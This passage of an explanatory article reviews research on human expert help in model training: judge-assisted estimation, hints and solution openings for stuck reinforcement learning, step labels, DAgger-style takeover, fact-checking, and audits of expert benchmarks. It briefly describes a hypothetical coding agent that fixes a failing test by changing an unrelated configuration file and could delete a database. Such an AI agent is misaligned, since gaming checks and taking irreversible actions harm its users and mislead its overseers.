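The judge's verdicts also make the estimate more precise. If the judge and the experts agree on 89% of the sample, the margin of error falls from about 2.8 points to 2.0. Experts working alone would have to check about 1,900 answers to match that precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and many model labels, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In this example $R^2$ is 0.51, so a judge that agrees with the experts 89% of the time reduces their work by only about half.

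The saving is smaller when errors are rare. By the formulas in the same paper, a judge that catches 80% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of good ones saves 59% of the human labels if 30% of the items are bad, but only 29% if 4% are bad. Developers whose data is fairly clean will therefore still need a lot of human labels to measure how clean it is. If the judge's verdicts are almost unrelated to the experts', using them can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to choose $\lambda$ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rough minimum correlation for one version of the method, which works out at 0.35 with 20 human labels and 0.14 with 100.

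Prediction-powered inference corrects the overall estimate but leaves the wrong labels in the dataset. It also needs expert verdicts on a random sample. Using only the items routed to experts would make the data look much worse than it is, because those items were the most doubtful.

Some researchers use a sample of human labels only to check whether a model's labels lead to the same conclusions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied 277,534 steps in the reasoning of AI models. Experts labelled 9,841 of them by type, such as forming a hypothesis or checking earlier work, and a model labelled the rest. The model agreed well with the experts overall but less well on rare types. The researchers then compared how often four types of step appeared in correct and incorrect solutions. For all four, the difference calculated from the model's labels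 fell within the range estimated from the experts' labels. But all four ranges included zero, so the experts' labels were not enough to establish whether any of these types was more common in correct solutions.

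## How human help restarts learning on problems the model cannot solve

When every attempt at a problem fails, the pipeline can easily detect this and call in an expert. Deciding what help the expert should give is harder. In some experiments, giving the model a full worked solution to imitate left it worse off than giving it a short hint or no help at all.

### Why a stuck model stays stuck

A model is *stuck* on a problem when its pass rate is so close to zero that it learns nothing from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, an attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the other rewards in its group. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the model. If one attempt succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. One success is therefore enough to start learning, but at a pass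 rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing one. A hint that raises the pass rate to 20% increases that chance to 97%. Without the hint, the model would need about 3,600 attempts for the same chance.

Models commonly fail every attempt at some training problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics dataset, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Many training recipes discard the problems the model never solves. Some of those may still be solvable, since a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem has a 28% chance of failing it 128 times in a row.

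Practice on easier problems might help indirectly. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes this as the only way standard GRPO can make progress on such problems, because all problems share the same model parameters. But in experiments by Qu and colleagues, adding easier problems lowered performance on the hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6% of them per attempt. Adding 256 easier problems cut this to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 cut it to 2.2%. The researchers think this happens because training keeps improving the model where it already earns rewards, at the expense of problems where it earns none. They also tried rewarding the model for less predictable wording, but its output became increasingly random and it didn't solve more problems.

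### Revealing the answer

The easiest help to give is the answer itself. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and questions with known answers. The model saw a few worked examples and wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model was wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for a justification. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on the justification as if the model had produced it without help. The improved model produced the data for the next round.

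In one of the worked examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the answer marked correct is "grocery cart." The justification is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 68.8% without the justification step and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the step raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The step added 8.5% of the available training questions on CommonsenseQA but just 0.5% on GSM8K. Even when given the answer to a mathematics problem, the model could rarely produce the steps leading to it.

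The model took both tests without seeing the answers, so the gains did not depend on continued help. However, the method accepts any justification that ends in the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues found some circular ones, in which the model wrote that the answer must have some property, that one option had it, and that this option was therefore correct. An expert who supplies only the answer can't prevent circular justifications.

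### Giving the opening of an expert's solution

Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human-written solution and told it to continue. For each problem, they tried openings of several lengths and chose the shortest that led to at least one success. Half of the training prompts included an opening, and half had only the problem. Training rewarded the model only for its own continuation, not for reproducing the expert's words.

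The researchers then tested the model without any openings. It succeeded on 15.5% of attempts at the hard training problems, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was 42.5%, compared with 32.9%. If every problem had a 15.5% pass rate, that chance would be 93%, so the model must have learned some problems well while remaining stuck on many others.

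New problems are a better test of whether the model learned a general skill. The model scored 37.8% on HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, with this method and 31.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, which is easier, the scores were 53.1% and 49.6%. When the researchers added 1,000 easier problems to the training set, the openings still improved the HMMT score by 3.4 points but made almost no difference on AIME. Openings seem to help most with problems near the limit of the model's ability.

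Learning to finish an expert's solution also helps a model start one. The researchers think this is because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. While continuing from the expert's opening, the model restates the expert's ideas and tries other routes to them, so it also practises from positions it could reach alone. To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the opening. It became better at problems with openings but worse at the same problems without them.

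A model that solves more problems during training may only have become better at using help, so developers need to measure its progress without that help.

### Graded hints

The opening of an expert's solution commits the model to the expert's approach. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses hints that leave more of the work to the model. The first kind names a relevant concept, the second outlines a plan and the third gives a concrete step. For the earlier chemistry question, the first hint might be that bulky bases reach exposed hydrogen atoms more easily. The second might be to compare the hydrogens that the base could remove, and the third might be that the base removes a hydrogen from a methyl group next to the carbon that holds the bromine.

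The model gets no hints for the first 15% of training, because it soon solves many problems that it fails at first. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the system adds hints bit by bit, starting with the most general, until one attempt succeeds. The successful attempt replaces one of the failed attempts in the group, so the advantages are no longer all zero.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 45.2% with ordinary GRPO to 50.9% with hints. The score was 48.4% with only the most concrete hints and 48.0% without them, so both general and concrete hints were useful. Giving hints from the start lowered the final score by a relative 9.2%. The rise from 30.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 is only four more problems on a test of 30, but the average also rose for all four of the other models in the study.

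Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model went from needing hints on a problem to solving it alone. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened 2,670 times early in training, while the same model went from complete failure to success 1,123 times with ordinary GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434.

DeepSeek-R1, rather than an expert, wrote these hints from reference solutions, and a weaker hint writer led to lower scores. At the frontier, where a developer has no stronger model to use, an expert could provide the solution and the developer's own model could turn it into hints. The experiments do not show how well this would work, because R1 was much stronger than the models it helped.

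### Mixing in outside solutions

LUFFY, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), groups seven of the model's own attempts with one complete outside solution, written by DeepSeek-R1. Unlike standard GRPO, it subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven attempts fail, the outside solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero, so the model learns to imitate the outside solution only when at least one of its own attempts fails.

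At first, the model mostly learned the parts of R1's solutions that it already found likely. In the basic method, the training signal for a token is roughly proportional to the probability $\pi$ that the model gives it, so a token with a 90% chance gets 90 times the weight of one with a 1% chance. But the unlikely token may be the new idea. LUFFY changes the weight to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi + \gamma)^2}, \quad \gamma = 0.1$$

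The two tokens then get weights of 0.090 and 0.083, which are nearly equal. (Both versions also include a factor that shrinks as a token approaches certainty.)

LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. On three tests from other fields, the two were almost equal, at 57.8% and 57.3%. The clearest sign that LUFFY can help a stuck model is that Llama-3.1-8B's rewards on a hard set of problems fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

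The table compares the four methods. In every case, the model took the final test without help.

| Method | Help during training | Source of the help | Test | Score without and with the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | correct answer | answers in the dataset | CommonsenseQA | 68.8%, 72.5% |
| POPE | opening of a solution | people | HMMT 2025 | 31.0%, 37.8% |
| Scaf-GRPO | graded hints | DeepSeek-R1, using reference solutions | seven mathematics tests | 45.2%, 50.9% |
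| LUFFY | one full solution per group | DeepSeek-R1 | six mathematics tests | 45.5%, 50.1% |

The rows cover different models and tests, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues did compare two of the methods directly by training LUFFY on their own data. LUFFY averaged 46.6%, and their method averaged 50.9%. All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the training problems had answers that a program could check. The results are good evidence that a small amount of help can restart learning in mathematics, but weaker evidence about frontier models or professional work.

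### Marking the first wrong step

An expert can also help by showing where a failed attempt went wrong. If a model gets the first seven steps of a solution right and the eighth wrong, a reward based on the final answer is the same as for an attempt that was wrong from the start. Labeling each step as right or wrong makes it possible to give the attempts in a group different rewards, even if all of them failed.

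The best-known dataset of such labels is PRM800K, which comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Without an answer key, finding the first mistake takes a person about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is right. Steps after a mistake are also hard to judge, because they may follow correctly from something false.

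The researchers mostly chose solutions for labelling that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model rated highly, since the model must have missed at least one error in each. In a smaller simulation that used a large reward model in place of the human labellers, labels from this kind of selection were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

They used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. In an invented example, four steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60 give a score of about 0.06, and the third step is the first place to look for an error.

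On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, and majority voting 61.3%. But Lightman and colleagues used their model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver. Their results show that step labels help find good reasoning, which is necessary but not sufficient for helping a stuck model.

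### What later work found about step labels

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate them automatically. The usual method takes a solution up to a given step, has a model complete it several times, and checks the final answers. *SCAN* (2025) uses this method and counts a step as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

This method works worst on the problems where a stuck model most needs help. Suppose a step is correct, but the model can finish the solution from there only 2% of the time. There is an 85% chance that eight completions all fail and the method marks the step as wrong. It can also mark a wrong step as correct if the model notices the error and recovers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes a way to correct these labeling errors, and reports that the labels depend heavily on which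 model writes the completions.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels from completions produced worse process reward models than labels from people or a model judge. The completion labels and the judge's labels agreed on the location of the error in about 40% of 860,000 examples. A model trained on only these examples located errors much better than one trained on the completion labels alone, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In programming, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that human reviewers checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%.

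People also need to agree on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench, a common test of error-finding, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. As training went on, one of the LeanPRM verifiers more often flagged a step before the one ProcessBench marked. The researchers suspect that the different definitions explain most of this gap, but they haven't tested this directly.

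LeanPRM labels each step by translating it into Lean, a proof checker, and the translation is another source of error. One solution correctly stated that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but Lean rejected the step because the translation referred to a library theorem in the wrong form. An expert could see at once that the mathematics was sound, so steps on which automatic methods conflict are good ones to send to a person.

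### Why mistakes compound in long tasks

In a long task, such as fixing a bug across several files, an early mistake affects the steps that follow. Expert demonstrations mostly show situations that experts get into, so a model trained on them may never have seen what to do after editing the wrong file. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which leads to situations even less like those in its training.

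Suppose a model has a chance $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake at each step, and after that gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of $T$ steps, a mistake at step $t$ spoils about $T - t$ later steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. With a 0.1% chance of a mistake, a 100-step task has about 5 wrong steps on average, and a 200-step task about 19. If the model could recover from each mistake immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

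In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these corrections together with the earlier demonstrations, and the process repeats. On-policy distillation, described earlier, applies the same idea with a stronger model in place of the expert.

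With DAgger, the expected error grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$ if two conditions hold. The learner must be able to imitate the expert well in the situations it actually reaches, and a single mistake must do limited harm if the expert acts correctly afterwards. The second condition fails when a mistake is irreversible, such as when a coding agent deletes the only copy of a database. Practice environments that can return to an earlier state are therefore useful for training as well as safety.

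### Taking over a failing attempt

In the original DAgger, the expert labels many separate situations, which is awkward when each one involves dozens of files or open windows. Taking control is often easier for the expert. For example, if a coding agent tries to fix a failing test by changing an unrelated configuration file, a programmer can reverse the change, open the error log, find the function responsible, and then hand the task back.

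The resulting *trajectory* (the full record of steps) contains the agent's mistake, the programmer's recovery and the agent's continuation. The developer can train the model to imitate the recovery but not the mistake. It can also restart the agent from the point where the programmer handed control back, let it make many attempts and reward those that pass the tests. This would use the programmer's work as POPE uses the opening of a solution. Restarting the agent requires a record that the developer can replay, so Li and colleagues recommend keeping the states, actions, failures and retries.

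Taking over can require a lot of supervision. OpenAI tried a form of it in the first phase of PRM800K, when labellers could write their own next step if all of the model's suggestions were wrong. Lightman and colleagues report that many solutions then continued with reasonable steps that made little progress, or needed constant correction. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first mistake. Current models would probably need help less often, but a person still has to follow a long task closely enough to know when to step in.

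The timing of the intervention also matters. A programmer who intervenes before the agent makes a mistake produces an ordinary demonstration, with no recovery for the model to learn from, but waiting too long may mean redoing most of the task. In Scaf-GRPO, giving hints from the start made the final model worse, which is a reason to let the agent try first, at least where its mistakes are easy to undo.

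### Are polished solutions worth imitating?

Experts usually write up a solution after finding it, and they leave out the failed approaches, the checks and the reasons they changed direction. A model attempting a new problem has to try approaches that may fail, check its work and decide when to change direction. If it is trained to imitate experts' written solutions, it may learn only how to present an answer.

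Qu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this. After they fine-tuned their model on full human solutions to the hard problems, it solved only 2.0% of those problems per attempt, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% before fine-tuning to 33.9%.

The missing search is probably only part of the reason. In another version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the short expert opening followed by the model's own successful continuation. Much of this text was in the model's own style, yet the AIME score still fell to 38.1%. Fine-tuning on a small set of solutions had made the model's output too predictable, so it explored fewer approaches, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this.

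Imitation worked much better for Yan and colleagues, whose model learned from tens of thousands of solutions by DeepSeek-R1. R1 writes out long reasoning in which it checks and corrects itself. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised the average mathematics score from 19.0% to 44.1%, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 48.2%, higher than reinforcement learning alone. But on the three tests from other fields, the fine-tuned model scored 47.5%, almost ten points below the model trained only by reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and very different amounts of data, so they can't show how much of the difference in results comes from R1's visible checking and correction.

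Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with human solutions in place of R1's, but could not get it to train stably. A frontier developer therefore can't assume that expert solutions can directly replace those of a stronger model. Asking experts to write down every false start might help, but the researchers consider it too expensive to have people write reasoning of the length and style that models produce.

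A polished solution is still valuable as a guide. The developer can start the model off with the solution's opening, turn its main ideas into hints and use its answer to check the model's, while the model does the searching itself. A solution with clear intermediate stages is therefore more useful than an elegant one that skips them. How well a model performs after copying an expert's solution is also only a partial measure of that solution's value.

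However, Qu and colleagues expect that guidance may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. A chemist's hint can lead a model to apply a principle it already knows, but if the model has never learned how a particular catalyst behaves, someone has to teach it that fact.

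## Correcting factual errors and handling unfamiliar cases

To teach a model a fact it lacks, someone must first find the false statement it makes instead. These false statements, which researchers often call hallucinations, usually appear among true ones, so developers check answers claim by claim.

### Correcting one answer

Suppose a model writes, "Strawberries contain vitamin C. Adults need 400 milligrams of it a day, and 100 grams of strawberries supply 58.8 milligrams." The checker, a person or another model, first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. The second claim becomes "Adults need 400 milligrams of vitamin C a day", because a search for "it" would find nothing useful. The checker then looks for evidence and marks each claim.

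| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries contain vitamin C | several sources agree | supported |
| Adults need 400 mg of vitamin C a day | a health page gives 40 mg | contradicted |
| 100 g of strawberries supply 58.8 mg | a US government database gives this figure, but another source gives a usual range of 5 to 50 mg | undecided |

The answer is fictional, but the evidence comes from a sample fact-check in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025). In that sample, the model found both figures for strawberries but mentioned only the higher one in its summary, an omission a hurried reader could easily miss.

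Next, the checker rewrites the answer: "Strawberries contain vitamin C. Adults need about 40 milligrams a day, and 100 grams of strawberries can supply that much, although the amount varies." The original and the correction go into the training data as a preference pair, with the correction marked as better. The two versions share most of their wording, so the pair mainly teaches the model facts rather than style. A developer can also use the correction alone as a demonstration.

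An undecided claim may still be true, because a search can miss the one page that confirms it. A checker that deletes every undecided claim will remove obscure but correct facts, which an expert could often confirm.

### Automatic checkers

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), was an early system for automating this checking with a language model and web searches. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) later tested it on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access checked each claim, and SAFE matched their majority verdict 84.5% of the time. It took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response. A newer checker in the same comparison agreed with the annotators more often at less than a seventh of the cost, even though it ran only one search per claim and SAFE ran five. Many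 of SAFE's extra searches returned the same results.

SAFE's way of splitting answers into claims also had problems. For *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators compared the claims SAFE extracted with those from a new method, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival checker, but a gap that large is hard to explain by bias alone.

### People and models checking together

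Jain and colleagues studied how to divide fact-checking between people and a model. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, and specially trained raters determined which were accurate. They then tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on demonstrations in which people split sentences into claims, searched the web, quoted their evidence and explained their verdicts. The model checked each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict became its confidence.

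The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowdworkers' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Using the crowdworkers' vote for those 280 sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of only about 30 correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

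Nine groups of crowdworkers then saw different parts of the model's work, and a tenth group worked without it. The table shows how often individual workers in three of the groups were right about the 280 difficult sentences.

| What workers saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
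| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy on these sentences.)

Workers who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts tended to adopt them even when they would have done better alone, a problem called *over-reliance*. This happened even though the display warned them that the verdict could be wrong. Adding the model's confidence score didn't solve the problem, and neither did a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These workers did not over-rely on the model, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, perhaps because they had so much to read. Quoted evidence worked best, probably because a quotation can be useful even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

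The researchers then collected more ratings from workers who saw the evidence. Their majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Practice probably accounts for some of this improvement, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the final round, individual workers without help were correct on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Showing workers the model's full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

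Expert contributors are presumably more like the practised workers than the beginners. A developer should therefore test whether a model's help makes its experts more accurate before building that help into their tools, and should hide the model's verdict at least until the expert has reached their own.

### How true facts can lead to false answers

A training set can make a model less truthful even if every claim in it is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S simple factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. The model answered each question 170 times, and the researchers classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. Benedict's location, for example, was classed as unknown because the model placed it in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere,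 but never in Hubbard County.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. The results fit a simple formula, in percentage points:

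$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. For a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% if the model learns only the known facts and 36.4% if it learns them all. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on such a mixture for a long time, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, almost exactly the predicted drop.

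This is awkward for developers, who pay experts largely for knowledge that their models lack. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the cause affects what developers should do. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They found the same decline on types of question that were not in the training set, which fits this explanation.

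Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline with newer models but favour a different explanation, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They trained a model on made-up facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes as names. Training on the realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, and it forgot more as the number of new facts grew. Even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar damage in both cases, so interference seems the better explanation, at least for this kind of short factual question.

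If interference is the main cause, a developer can teach new facts as long as it protects the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after brief training on familiar facts. They then trained the model on new facts with a penalty for predictions that differed from the copy's, a method called *self-distillation*. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on familiar facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With the penalty, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. On more realistic instruction data, the penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

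Mixing old facts into the new training data is a simpler remedy, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that it only partly prevents the damage. Kaplan and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a frontier developer would have to check whether the penalty works as well on a much larger model.

### Teaching a model to decline

A developer can also train the model to say that it doesn't know. For training questions the model couldn't already answer, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, the share of correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Long training no longer lowered the accuracy of the answers it gave.

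Meta used a similar method for Llama 3, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls *knowledge probing*. It starts with a passage from the pre-training data. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage, then answers the question several times without seeing the passage. Llama 3 then scores each answer for correctness against the passage and for how informative it is. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, and Meta trains it to give that refusal to the question.

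Knowledge probing needs no human labels, but it relies on the passage being true, and pre-training data contains errors. Meta therefore also collected a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Experts' time is better spent on these topics than on the many questions where the passage is reliable.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to individual claims. They split human-written answers to 3,468 prompts into claims. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each question. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed, and another model rewrote the answers without the rejected ones.

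A 4-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on the rewritten answers and asked for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, up from 36.0% with the original answers. But the model refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 before, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. The refusals were mostly about people on whom the ordinary model had made false claims.

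Becker and colleagues also split the model's own answers into claims, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and rewrote the answers without the unsupported ones. A model trained on these answers reached only 42.3%, with 6 refusals. The two training sets began with different answers, which limits the comparison, but the result suggests that making training data true is not enough.

Reinforcement learning offers more control over when the model declines. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward for answering is

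$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

so answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 50%. A developer can change this threshold. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the model should answer only when $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. For a drug dose, a penalty of 9 would set the threshold at 90%. A pharmacist could help decide how large the penalty should be. If declining earns the same reward as a wrong answer, guessing is always at least as good.

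The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with relevant documents supplied. False answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training with a simple right-or-wrong reward produced slightly more correct answers, at 60.3%, but twice as many false ones, at 39.5%.

TruthRL also kept more correct answers than fine-tuning on "I don't know" responses. On four tests taken without documents, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B averaged 9.8% correct answers and 11.3% false ones, while the version trained with TruthRL averaged 18.6% correct and 12.9% false. The fine-tuned model had learned to decline many questions it could have answered.

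### Why generated variations miss unfamiliar cases

Declining to answer an unfamiliar question is safe, but it doesn't help a patient with a rare disease. A developer might try to prepare the model by having it generate more medical cases. If the model writes about a particular disease in one case out of a million, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100,000 generated cases will involve it. The developer can ask for the disease by name, but only if someone has thought of it, and the model will still describe the symptoms it already associates with that name. If it confuses the disease with a more common one, generating thousands of cases with different patient ages and medications will repeat the same mistake.

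Giving the model a reliable document helps, but the model tends to stay close to the text. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) compared generated and human-written claims and questions based on the same passages, and the generated ones shared more phrases with the passages. This matters because a patient describing symptoms is unlikely to use a textbook's wording. However, the generated questions drew on more parts of each passage, while people mostly asked about the beginning. A model given a good document may therefore cover it more thoroughly than a tired annotator would.

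Variation is likely to fall short in a different way in each field, and specialists can add different things.

| Unfamiliar case | What variation tends to produce | What a specialist can add |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | a common disease with minor changes | a real case and the finding that sets it apart |
| Local law | the rule that applies in most places | the local exception, with its source and date |
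| Recent event | the situation before the event | a dated source and questions about what changed |
| Less common language | translated English | natural wording and the right level of formality |
| Unusual software | code for a more popular tool | a working example and real error messages |

Polish is a well-documented example, though far from the rarest language. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis et al., 2026) describes a Polish model built from Mistral 7B, which was not designed for Polish. Good Polish instruction data was scarce, so annotators wrote instructions and conversations by hand, and they continue to expand and refine them. The developers also had models generate more from documents in the pre-training data, which includes Polish court rulings and parliamentary debates. They fine-tuned Bielik on 20 million examples, far more than the annotators could have written.

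One aim was to teach the model to adapt to different levels of formality. Polish speakers normally address a stranger as *Pan* or *Pani* and a friend as *ty*, but English uses "you" for both. When a model translates an English customer-service conversation into Polish, the word "you" doesn't indicate which form to use. A Polish annotator can choose the correct form without thinking about it.

Bielik outperformed many larger models, but it also had more than a trillion tokens of additional pre-training, so the result doesn't show how much the annotators contributed.

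For facts, as opposed to language skills, it may be better to put the specialist's knowledge in a document that the model can look up. Becker and colleagues argue that new facts are better suited to retrieval or further pre-training than to fine-tuning. The results for TruthRL also support retrieval. Across four tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.0% correct answers without documents and 44.4% with them, and it gave slightly fewer false answers when it had the documents.

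A housing lawyer, for example, could write a note on one city's rent rules and a set of questions about it, including some that the note doesn't answer. Training would reward the model for finding and applying the right rule, and for declining to answer when the note doesn't cover the question. If the city changes its rules, the lawyer only has to update the note. A model that had memorised the old rule would keep repeating it until the developer trained it again.

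## How accurate expert data is and how its errors are caught

The lawyer's note helps only if the rules in it are right, and outsiders usually can't check them because developers keep their training data private. The best public evidence on experts' accuracy comes from tests that experts wrote or vetted, since anyone can download these and check the answers.

### Audits of expert tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields. The organisers, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted only questions that leading models had failed. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent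 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One likely reason is that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

The organisers' own reviews produced lower figures. Experts disagreed on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how each side counted. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature and the organisers looked for disagreement between experts, and neither is quite the same as an error.

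Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba checked the whole test in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They passed 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were repaired or left uncertain had wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the worked solution or the notation, and many uncertain questions needed expertise that the team did not have. Eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repairs on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, apparently because they had been losing marks for correct answers. Some of the gain could be circular, though, because the team also used models' answers as evidence for the repairs.

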